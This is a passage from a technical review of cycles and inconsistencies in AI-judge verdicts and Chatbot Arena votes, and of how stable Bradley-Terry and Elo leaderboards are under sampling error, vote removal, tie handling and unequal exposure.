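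*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) reports a rate of 34.7%, but for majority cycles. The researchers used ten AI judges' scores for 63 chatbots on Arena-Hard, another set of test prompts. Each judge had scored every answer separately, so its scores couldn't form a cycle on any single question. The researchers built 3,600 profiles, each consisting of one judge, seven chatbots of similar ability and five questions. In each profile, each question counted as one vote, and one chatbot beat another if it had the higher score on more of the questions. Of these profiles, 1,249 had at least one majority cycle.

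A profile of seven chatbots has 35 triples, of which at most 14 can be cyclic, so if 34.7% of profiles have a cycle, between 1% and 14% of all triples are cyclic. If each question had ranked the chatbots at random, about 7% of triples would be cyclic, the same as for five people with random rankings. The share of profiles with a cycle was 29.5% for the strongest seven chatbots, 40.8% for a group in the lower half and 22.3% for the weakest seven. Close results were probably common, because the chatbots in each group ranked next to each other in ability and each majority came from only five questions.

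| Study | Judges | Items compared | Unit counted | Reported rate | Cyclic share of triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 answers per prompt | Prompts with a conflict, ties included | 4.0–8.4%, 20.9–22.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 7 answers per prompt | Answers in a cluster | 68% | Unknown |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 answers per prompt | Prompts with a cycle | 5.0%, 8.2% | About 1.3–4.1% |
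| Pokharel and colleagues | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 325–698 cases | Triples, as a coefficient of consistency | 0.79–0.93 | 1.8–5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and Yan | Ten judges | 7 chatbots, 5 questions | Profiles with a majority cycle | 34.7% | 1–14% (majority cycles) |

Where individual judges' rates can be converted to triples, they are all about 5% or less. These rates can't be used to rank the judges, because the prompts and the closeness of the answers differed between studies, and Xu and colleagues averaged four calls before counting, which removes some errors. The table can't show whether GPT-5.2 is more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo, for example. According to Pokharel and colleagues, *TrustJudge* (2026) uses another unit, the share of sets of a given size that contain a violation.

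### Whether the cycles exceed random error

If a judge's errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, its cycle rate is half its flip rate. Yagubyan reported flip rates of about 14%, which would imply cycles in about 7% of triples, or in at least 9% once the flip rates are converted to retest rates. The individual judges in the table all have cycle rates well below both figures.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because Yagubyan's main figures come from a temperature of 1 and from answers of deliberately similar quality. At temperature 0, excluding ties, the same two judges had retest rates of 3% to 15%, which would predict cycle rates of about 1% to 7%. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rates, also at temperature 0, were no higher, at 0.2% to 2.9%, though averaging over four calls helped keep them low.

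A better comparison uses the same judge on the same answers. With the three close chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo changed about 40% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. If a developer runs each comparison once in a random order and later repeats the process, the order will differ on half of the pairs, so about 20% of the verdicts will flip. That predicts a cycle rate of 10%. The actual conflict rate for single calls in a random order was also about 10%, judging from the 17% reduction from averaging. That figure includes conflicts with ties, so the rate of true cycles was probably lower. The effect of answer order is therefore enough to explain about as many cycles as this judge produced.

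Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute most cycles to random error, but this depends on their statistical model of the judge's mistakes. The cycle rate alone doesn't show whether a judge slips at random or repeats the same cycle every time. For GPT-5.2, random error would explain the measured cycles if the judge flipped between 2.5% and 5% of its verdicts on a retest.

There is a hint of such repetition in the results of Pokharel and colleagues. On housing cases involving families, Qwen2.5 7B had more cycles than Llama 3 8B (5.2% of triples compared with 3.4%), but its final rankings were more stable. Kendall's tau between rankings from two separate samples of comparisons was 0.93 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. If all the cycles came from the same kind of random slip, the judge with more cycles should normally have less stable rankings.

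When some pairs are harder to judge than others, random error can produce more or fewer cycles than the rule of one half predicts. A total above the prediction therefore would not prove that a judge's preferences are circular, and a judge with a total below it could still have some genuine cycles.

A direct test would follow Birnbaum's advice and have the same judge repeat whole triples in fresh sessions, with the order of the answers randomized again. If the judge had a true ranking and a 5% error rate on every pair, only about 4% of the cycles from the first run would recur in the same direction. If it chose at random on all three pairs, one in eight would. A judge whose criteria really are circular would repeat most of its cycles.

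## Leaderboard votes: whether chatbots beat each other in circles

Each visitor to Chatbot Arena normally judges one pair of answers to their own prompt, so the votes can contain majority cycles among chatbots but can't show whether any one visitor's preferences are cyclic.

Differences between prompts can produce a majority cycle, just as differences between voters can. Suppose coding, writing and translation prompts are equally common, and every voter ranks the chatbots A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on writing and C > A > B on translation. Most votes then favor A over B, B over C and C over A, even though the voters agree on every prompt.

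Many triples can't be checked for cycles, because chatbots from different periods may never have been compared directly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had any votes, and those pairs averaged about 400 votes each.

### How chance produces cycles

Suppose three chatbots fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 54% of the time, so there is no cycle. Each pair gets 200 votes, with no ties. A should win about 104 of the 200 votes against B, but the standard error is 7 votes, so B wins the majority 28.6% of the time. C has the same chance of winning the majority against B and a 12.8% chance of winning it against A.

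The votes can then show a cycle in two ways:

- C wins the majority against A, while the other two results are correct: 0.714 × 0.714 × 0.128 = 6.5%
- B wins the majority against A and C wins it against B, while A still beats C: 0.286 × 0.286 × 0.872 = 7.1%

Together, they produce an apparent cycle about 14% of the time, assuming a coin toss settles any 100–100 split. Leaving out triples with an even split reduces the figure to 11%.

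A real cycle can also be hard to detect. The last column of this table shows what happens if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 52% of the time.

| Votes per pair | Chance of an apparent cycle when there is none | Chance of an apparent cycle when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 89% |

With 200 votes per pair, an apparent cycle is therefore weak evidence of a real one. The evidence is weaker still if a researcher found the cycle by searching many triples of chatbots, and 129 chatbots form almost 350,000 triples.

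### Cycles counted in Arena votes

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, counted 393 cyclic triples among 57 chatbots in an early set of 244,978 Arena votes, or 1.3% of the 29,260 possible triples. Some pairs may never have been compared, so the percentage could be higher among triples with votes on all three pairs.

Daynauth and colleagues counted any majority above 50%, however small, so the 393 cycles include some that arose by chance. They argued that the inconsistencies were insignificant using Kendall and Smith's test, which compares the number of cycles with the roughly 7,300 that coin tosses would produce here. The test shows that the votes were far from random, but not whether chance explains the cycles that remain.

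A rough calculation suggests that sampling error alone could explain the 1.3% of triples that look cyclic. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, that every pair has the average of 153 votes, and that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a chatbot one standard deviation above the average beats an average one 62% of the time. Sampling error would then make about 1.4% of triples look cyclic, or 1.0% if the standard deviation were 0.6. GPT-4 Turbo's record of 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses is roughly what the best of 57 chatbots would achieve with such a spread. The actual votes were very uneven across chatbots, so the match is only approximate.

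The same researchers found that 19 of the 165 triples (11.5%) were cyclic among the 11 models in SLAM, a smaller dataset of human comparisons on specific tasks. But each pair had only about 52 votes, so chance had more influence.

*Ranking Unraveled* also reports two larger figures that are easy to mistake for evidence of cycles. In a majority chain, one chatbot beat a second and the second beat a third, and a ranking preserves the chain if it lists the three in that order. The paper's Bradley-Terry ranking preserved 77.3% of the majority chains in the Arena votes, and its Elo ranking preserved 68.2%.

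The missing 22.7% is not a cycle rate, because a ranking can break a chain even when there is no cycle. If A won 51% of its matches against B but did much worse than B against everyone else, the Bradley-Terry model would rank B above A, and every chain with A just before B would count as broken. The share of broken chains also depends on the ranking method. Elo preserved fewer chains, even though both rankings came from the same votes and therefore the same cycles.

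Cycles can explain only a small part of the loss of 22.7 percentage points. Each cyclic triple contains three chains, and a ranking can preserve at most one of them, so 393 cycles would break at least 786 chains. If every pair had a clear majority, there would be about 30,000 chains, and the cycles would account for about 2.6 percentage points of the loss.

### Reported cycles and missing vote counts

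*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) checks five sets of Arena votes for a model that beats all the others, because its method for finding the best model requires one. Every set had such a model, but in three of them the models had no complete order.

| Arena votes | Model that beat all the others | Violation of a complete order |
|---|---|---|
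| Text chat, 2023 | GPT-4 | RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B, which beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy, but RWKV did not beat GPT4All |
| Text, five newer models | Llama 4 Maverick | None |
| Questions about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Image generation, eight unnamed models | Model A | B beat D, D beat C, and C beat B |
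| Search | Perplexity's Reasoning Pro | None |

The violation in the 2023 votes may not be a cycle, because the paper's definition is met whether RWKV lost to GPT4All or split its votes evenly with it. Gharat and colleagues list two other violations in that set, neither of which requires a cycle. In the first, RWKV beat Alpaca-13B, which beat Dolly v2 12B, but RWKV's margin over Dolly was smaller than the larger of those two margins. In the second, ChatGLM beat GPT4All, although GPT4All's total margin across all opponents was at least as large as ChatGLM's. The Bradley-Terry model rules out both patterns in true win rates, but sampling error can produce either.

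Gharat and colleagues selected chatbots from the 2023 set so that every pair had at least one vote, but don't report the number of votes per pair. A pair with one vote has a win rate of 0% or 100%, so the listed violations could be based on very few votes.

The image-generation cycle had win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%. It takes about 10,000 votes to put a 51% win rate two standard errors above an even split, and about 2,500 for a 52% win rate. Without the vote counts, we can't tell whether this cycle would remain after more voting. The two sets without cycles are also limited evidence against cycles, because the researchers included only models with published prices, and the text set's five models form just ten triples.

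### Closely related chatbots

The strongest evidence against giving each chatbot a single score comes from the margins by which chatbots win. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1,799,991 Arena votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024 to test whether votes between related chatbots are more one-sided than their scores predict.

They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

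log-odds that A beats B = k(a − b).

For unrelated chatbots, k is 1. The researchers estimated k separately for versions of the same model, different sizes from one generation, and other models from the same company. They identified these relationships from public names and documentation before using any votes. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%.

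| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Multiplier with all ties kept | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

The pair counts are for the 2023–24 votes, and the main estimates leave out ties. Related chatbots tied more often, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated chatbots. Keeping the ties reduced the estimate for versions considerably, so the size of that effect depends on how the statistical model handles ties. The 2025 votes covered 53 newer chatbots. The three multipliers together differed significantly from 1, but there were too few votes to show that each one did separately.

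Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting scores to all the votes. For each pair of chatbots, they predicted the head-to-head result from a separate set of votes, the two chatbots' matches against shared opponents. They predicted that Llama 3 70B would beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the pair's 7,797 decisive matches. The difference is more than four percentage points, and the standard error of the direct result is about half a point.

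Across all pairs of unrelated models, the log-odds in direct matches were 0.99 times the prediction from shared opponents, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that the Bradley-Terry model implies. The ratio was 1.28 for two versions of the same model, 1.23 for two sizes of the same model and 1.10 for other pairs from the same company.

The timing of matches doesn't seem to explain the difference. Arena shows new chatbots to visitors more often after launch, often against their predecessors. But when the researchers excluded matches from each chatbot's first four weeks, the multiplier for versions rose to 1.64. Giving every chatbot a separate score each week left it at 1.36.

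One explanation is that related chatbots write similar answers. Suppose a voter's liking for an answer is the chatbot's score plus a random part that depends on the voter and the prompt. If two answers have the same layout and the voter dislikes it, the dislike affects both and cancels out. The voter then decides on the few remaining differences, so the better chatbot wins more reliably. If the random parts have a correlation of ρ for related chatbots and ρ₀ for unrelated ones, the multiplier is approximately

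k = √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)).

With ρ₀ = 0, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

Similarity of wording predicted more decisive votes. In the 2025 data, knowing the chatbots' relationship added almost nothing to that prediction. In a 2024 release that included the answers, formatting was the best single predictor, but knowing the relationship still improved the prediction. In both datasets, wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning did. Related chatbots also share training methods and strengths, so this association doesn't prove that similar wording makes voters more decisive.

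### Larger margins without a cycle

A multiplier changes how often the favored chatbot wins, but not which chatbot is favored. Suppose a new version of a chatbot beats an unrelated competitor 52.5% of the time, and the competitor beats the old version 52.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the new version will beat the old one 55% of the time, and a multiplier of 1.37 raises that to 57%. One score per chatbot can't produce all three win rates, but the new version still comes first and the old one last. There is no cycle, because that would require the old version to beat the new one more than half the time.

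The same is true of a more flexible model that Ameli and colleagues fitted to Arena votes. It divides the gap between two chatbots' average scores by a positive number specific to that pair, which reflects how closely the random variations in their scores are related. Because the number is positive, the chatbot with the higher average score always has the better chance of winning.

This flexibility improved the fit only slightly. It raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645 but lowered the average logarithmic penalty on the decisive votes used for fitting from 0.6351 to 0.6342. In a version that included ties, the same addition lowered the penalty from 1.0095 to 1.0089, while a more detailed description of which chatbots tend to tie lowered it to 1.0050.

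*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also lets decisiveness vary between pairs. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Xing found that Arena votes violate the rule of one score per chatbot and attributed this to voters' limited attention. If so, votes should be less decisive when two chatbots are hard to tell apart. The extra ties between related chatbots could fit this explanation, but the decisive votes between them show the opposite pattern.

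Bakshi and colleagues also looked for cycles using a model that can represent them, which describes each chatbot with several numbers instead of one score. They tested its predictions on a random fifth of the votes, on pairs of chatbots that never appeared together in its training data, and on votes from a later period.

More flexible models barely improved on the standard Bradley-Terry model with ties, which had an average penalty of about 1.05 per vote. None of those that had to learn special pairs from the votes alone reduced this penalty by more than 0.0002 overall, and they did worse than the standard model on unseen pairs. The correction for related chatbots reduced the penalty by 0.00096 on random votes from 2023–24, and most of that gain came from predicting ties.

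The result is better evidence against strong cycles than against weak ones. If three chatbots beat each other in a circle 60% of the time, a model that treats them as equal has a penalty about 0.02 higher per decisive vote than a perfect model. If only 1% of decisive votes involved such pairs, a perfect model could reduce the overall penalty by 0.0002. With win rates of 52%, the difference per vote is only 0.0008, so a quarter of decisive votes could involve cycles before the possible gain reached 0.0002. A model also needs enough votes to learn a cycle, so a small gain doesn't prove that there were no cycles.

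The votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model by more than sampling error. In the 2023–24 data, the squared differences between predicted and actual results were 1.71 times as large as chance alone would produce. With an average of 430 decisive votes per pair, that implies an additional deviation of about two percentage points in a typical win rate. The ratio was only 1.13 in 2025, but with about 90 decisive votes per pair, it implies a deviation of almost the same size.

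A two-point deviation can reverse the majority between closely matched chatbots, so some weak cycles may be real and would remain no matter how many people voted. The overall ratio doesn't show how often this happens. Deviations can also change the size of a win without reversing it, and several votes from the same visitor can make the results vary more than independent votes would.

The failure of a single score has only a small practical effect on predictions of a chatbot's record against a close relative. On held-out votes from 2023–24, the single score predicted log-odds that were about 9% too close to even. The correction roughly halved this error, but a test on newer chatbots was inconclusive. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes would determine a new version's win rate against the old one to within three percentage points, without using either the single score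 or the correction.

The correction barely affected the leaderboard. The largest change was eight Elo points, and no two versions or sizes of the same model changed order. About 89% of votes were between unrelated chatbots, so errors in predicting matches between related ones had little influence on the scores.

### Differences between voters and prompts

Pooling votes across different kinds of prompts can make results between related chatbots look unusually decisive, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for every prompt. For example, a new version of a chatbot might beat the old one 60% of the time on both coding and writing, while both versions are much better than an unrelated competitor at coding and much worse at writing.

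| Match | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version against the competitor | 85% | 21% | 53% |
| Old version against the competitor | 79% | 15% | 47% |
| New version against the old version | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Based on each version's average results against the competitor, the new version should beat the old one 56% of the time, but it wins 60%. The versions share strengths and weaknesses, which nearly cancel out in those averages and have no effect when the versions are compared directly. Two groups of voters with different tastes could produce the same numbers.

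Bakshi and colleagues tried to remove this effect by sorting prompts into 20 topics and scoring each chatbot separately on each one. The multipliers remained above 1 and rose in the 2025 votes, to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for other models from the same company. But a topic still contains many different prompts, and the voters on each topic can also differ.

They got closer to a direct test with AI judges, which can repeatedly compare answers to the same prompt. Four judges chose among answers that eight models gave to 200 prompts. Some choices included answers from two related models and an unrelated one. Others replaced one of the related models with another unrelated model of similar strength. If answers from related models compete mainly with each other, adding a related model's answer should take more votes from its relative's answer than from the unrelated model's.

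When the researchers pooled the prompts, the log-odds of choosing the unrelated answer over the remaining related one rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within each prompt, the average increase was only 0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.09), though two of the judges still showed a clear increase. This suggests that pooling explains some of the effect for AI judges, but it can't show how much of the effect in human votes comes from pooling.

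The votes could also show a cycle that no single type of prompt contains, if different pairs of chatbots are judged on different mixes of prompts. Suppose that on everyday questions A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55%, and A beats C 60%, while on coding C beats A 60%. If visitors judge the first two pairs only on everyday questions, but 60% of the matches between A and C are about coding, A wins 48% of its matches against C. The combined votes then show A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

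Arena's mix of prompts seems similar for related and unrelated pairs. When Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the votes to match on difficulty, coding, language and position in the conversation, the multiplier for versions remained 1.37, but they didn't apply this check to individual cycles.

Arena's votes can't show whether a cycle occurs within one person's verdicts, among people judging the same answers, or only after averaging over prompts. To find out, researchers would need several people to each compare all three pairs of answers to the same prompts.

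## Leaderboard ratings: how easily the order changes

A leaderboard's order can change even when the votes contain no cycle. Two chatbots may have nearly equal scores, or too few votes to tell them apart. Different voters may want different things. Some rating methods give different results when the same matches arrive in a different sequence.

### The sequence of matches

Elo, the method Arena used at first, updates the ratings after every match. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, write the update for player A as

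new rating = old rating + η(S − p),

where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, p is A's chance of winning according to the current ratings, and η sets the size of the step. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Suppose that chatbots A and B both start at 1,000 points on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and that η is 32. They play three matches, and A wins two.

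| Sequence | A after match 1 | A after match 2 | A after match 3 | A's final lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, A wins, B wins | 1,016.0 | 1,030.5 | 1,011.7 | 23.5 |
| B wins, A wins, A wins | 984.0 | 1,001.5 | 1,017.3 | 34.7 |

The Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 120 points for both sequences because it uses only each side's total wins, and two wins to one means odds of 2 to 1. Elo's leads are smaller because three matches can't move the ratings far from their starting point.

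Elo gives recent matches more weight, so the order of matches can decide which model leads. If A beats B ten times and then loses to B six times, B finishes 26 points ahead. Giving more weight to recent results makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but less sense for a fixed version of a chatbot. A smaller η weakens the effect, but the ratings then take more matches to move away from their starting values.

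### Who plays whom

A Bradley-Terry fit does not depend on the order in which matches are played, but when no set of scores can reproduce the true win rates, it does depend on how often each pair meets. Hamilton and colleagues studied Elo in this case, assuming that each pair meets at a fixed rate and that a chain of matches connects every player to every other. Under those conditions, exactly one set of Elo ratings has an expected change of zero, and it is also the best Bradley-Terry fit.

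Suppose chatbot A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If A and C never meet, A ends up 70 points above B and 141 above C. If A and B never meet, B ends up 70 points above C and 141 above A. If all three pairs meet equally often, the chatbots have the same rating.

Hamilton and colleagues call the condition for this result intransitivity, but their proof doesn't require a cycle. It applies whenever the log-odds of winning can't all be written as differences between scores, as with the unusually one-sided votes between related chatbots. The schedule can then change the scores and sometimes the order, just as the choice of baseline did in AI-judged rankings.

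Arena's designers proposed a correction for the fact that some pairs of chatbots are compared more often than others. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would pick that pair, so a rare pair counts as much as a common one. The correction can't supply results for pairs that were never compared, and it makes the scores noisier because the few votes on a rare pair count heavily.

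### Close scores

Even with an ideal schedule, chance can put two similarly strong chatbots in the wrong order. One public Arena dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots, an average of about 1,800 matches per chatbot. If the favorite typically has a 72% chance of winning, a score based on 1,800 matches has a standard error of about 9 points, and the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 13. The table shows how often the votes would then put two chatbots in the wrong order, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds and votes are independent.

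| True gap in points | Better chatbot's win rate | Wrong order, 1,800 matches each | Wrong order, 18,000 matches each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 47% | 40% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 52.9% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 57.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With a modest number of votes, sampling error therefore won't reverse a 50-point lead, but the order of two chatbots one point apart is close to a coin toss even with ten times as many votes.

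### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two chatbots' scores, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to confirm the result. Removing two of the 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap first and second place, held by two preview versions of GPT-4.

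In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to much weaker chatbots, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 led originally, but removing a chatbot's losses raises its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up from second. When the researchers showed GPT-5.1 the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. The two voters may have made mistakes or had unusual tastes.

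Unexpected results have the most influence. Removing a loss raises a chatbot's score roughly in proportion to its predicted chance of winning that match. A loss in a match it had a 90% chance of winning therefore counts almost twice as much as a loss in an even match. For a chatbot with 1,800 matches, removing two such upsets adds only about one point. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 was therefore probably a point or less, far below the standard error of 13.

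Random removals fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the leader stayed the same in 77 runs. Removing 1% at random typically moves a rating gap with a standard error of 13 points by about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead would survive about 77% of the time. In the eight other datasets they tested, the leader never changed.

The order can change this easily without a cycle. If chatbot A beats chatbot B in 5,001 of 10,000 matches, removing three of A's wins puts B ahead, and two chatbots can't form a cycle. The leader was also harder to overtake when its closest rivals were missing. After Huang and colleagues deleted every match involving the runner-up, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and without the chatbots in second to fifth place they had to remove 63.

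In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the test and also reversed or added votes. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
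| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Questions about images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

Both teams used approximations to choose the votes, so smaller sets than the ones they found may exist. Where the two removal counts differ, the lower one is probably closer to the true minimum. Reversing a vote usually has more effect than removing it, because it takes a win from one chatbot and gives it to the other.

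Adding nine matches was also enough in the human Arena votes, even though Oyarhoseini and colleagues let the higher-rated chatbot win every added match. A chatbot's score rises after any win, even an expected one. In real voting, the favorite would lose some of these matches, so if the Bradley-Terry model held, extra matches wouldn't raise its score on average.

The order on MT-Bench was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully written questions may explain this. A simpler explanation is that it compares only six chatbots, whose ratings may be further apart. The expert annotators can't be the whole explanation, because the order was also fairly stable in the version with AI judges, where changing it required removing 40 of 2,400 votes.

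The full Arena ranking was much more stable than the top position. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 votes they expected to disrupt the full ranking most, the new ranking still had a Kendall's tau of about 0.985 with the original, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 chatbots changed order. Reversing 30 random votes had almost no effect.

Deliberately dishonest votes can also change close ranks, and researchers have proposed defenses against them.

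### Shared ranks

Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score and uses the intervals to assign ranks. A chatbot's rank is one plus the number of chatbots whose entire interval lies above its own, so several chatbots can share first place.

This rule avoids ordering chatbots that the votes can't separate, but it can still give different ranks to chatbots with overlapping intervals. Suppose A's interval runs from 20 to 30 points, B's from 12 to 22, and C's from 5 to 15. A and B tie for first because their intervals overlap. C ranks second because its interval is entirely below A's, even though it overlaps with B's.

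The intervals also have sharp boundaries, so a small change can make two of them overlap or separate. Huang and colleagues needed to remove 29 of the 57,477 human votes to change which chatbots shared first place, compared with two votes under the simple ranking. They counted any addition to the group in first place as a change, so this doesn't mean that a clearly worse chatbot became the sole leader.

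Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower chatbot had to overtake its neighbor by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. For the chatbots in 22nd and 23rd place, meeting this test took 19 removals, while reversing their scores took two. They had chosen the neighbors closest to meeting the test, so these figures may not be typical. Across their datasets, a change that met the stricter test took about 13 times as many actions on average as a simple reversal, and in some cases even changing 5% of the data didn't produce one.

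### What a tie counts for

Arena's calculation counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each chatbot. Its developers have also suggested leaving ties out, according to Huang and colleagues. The choice can change the order, as in this example of two chatbots that each play 100 matches against the same opponent:

| Chatbot | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half a win |
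|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 30 | 10 | 66.7% | 65% |
| Y | 42 | 18 | 40 | 70% | 62% |

Y ranks first without ties and X ranks first with them. Which order is better depends on why people voted for a tie. If Y and its opponent gave equally good answers to difficult questions, the ties are evidence that the two are close in ability. If Y happened to get many easy questions that any chatbot could answer, the ties mostly reflect how easy the questions were, and counting them lowers Y's score unfairly.

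### Unequal access to the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* used data on two million matches and 243 chatbots to examine how Arena's policies affected the ratings. The paper discloses that many of its researchers worked for Cohere, which submits its models to Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena showed some companies' chatbots far more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches, about ten times the highest share for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. If one chatbot has a tenth as many votes as another, the standard error of its rating is about three times as large, so its rank is less certain. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, unequal exposure alone wouldn't favor either chatbot.

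More matches also give a company more data to train on. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with open weights received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses prompts similar to Arena's, so the gain may not carry over to other uses.

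The researchers also found that Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Basing the final score only on votes collected after the release would remove that error, but a version that Arena's voters really preferred would keep its advantage. The researchers also point out that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use.

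In November 2024, before the paper appeared, the researchers asked Arena's organizers about the differences in exposure. Arena responded in December by publishing a policy that committed it to a consistent sampling rate across models. The researchers say they continued to see differences. They recommend that Arena publish the score of every version it tests and limit private testing, for example to three versions per company at a time.

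Retiring chatbots can also change the ranking of those that remain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested an extreme case by deleting every vote on the most influential chatbot, which removed 6.2% of the set of 57,477 votes. Of the other 63 chatbots, 28 changed rank, and one moved by 10 places. Retirement can be less disruptive than this, because a retired chatbot's old votes can stay in the calculation.

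### Voters and tasks that pull in different directions

Collecting more votes doesn't settle the order if the order depends on who votes or what they ask. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time on coding prompts, and B beats A 60% of the time on writing prompts. B leads if 45% of the prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, but A leads if the coding share rises to 55%. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues that such differences can make a single ranking misleading even when nobody manipulates it, and recommends a small set of rankings instead.

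Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which two very different populations produce identical pairwise results. In the first population, 60% of people rank six chatbots from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, and every group's favorite is a, b or c. In both populations, each chatbot beats every chatbot later in the alphabet 60% to 40%, so there is no cycle and the Bradley-Terry ranking runs from a to f.

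In the second population, someone who tries the top three chatbots will find their favorite. In the first, the top three are the chatbots that 40% of people like least. If that group grew to 51% of voters, the entire leaderboard would reverse.

To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k chatbots meets it if no more than 1/k of people prefer the same excluded chatbot to every chatbot on the list. The top three in the first population fail because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. In experiments based partly on Arena data, the researchers found that the usual Bradley-Terry ranking can also fail it.

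They designed an alternative ranking method with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is weak for short lists. When the method chooses a single list of k chatbots, the guarantee allows up to roughly 16/k of people to prefer the same excluded chatbot, which is no restriction when k is 16 or less. They report that the method did better than this in their experiments. It assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and never contradicts it, and it needs several comparisons from the same person, which Arena doesn't normally collect.

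Another option is to let the ranking depend on the task. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), by a team that includes several of Chatbot Arena's creators, uses Arena votes to estimate separate Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. One chatbot could then lead on coding and another on writing, but two people who ask the same question and want different answers would still get the same ranking.

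## What a single score does with cyclic and contradictory labels

A Bradley-Terry fit turns almost any set of labels into scores, even if the labels contradict each other or form a cycle. The scores themselves don't show whether the labels were consistent.

### Contradictory labels on one pair

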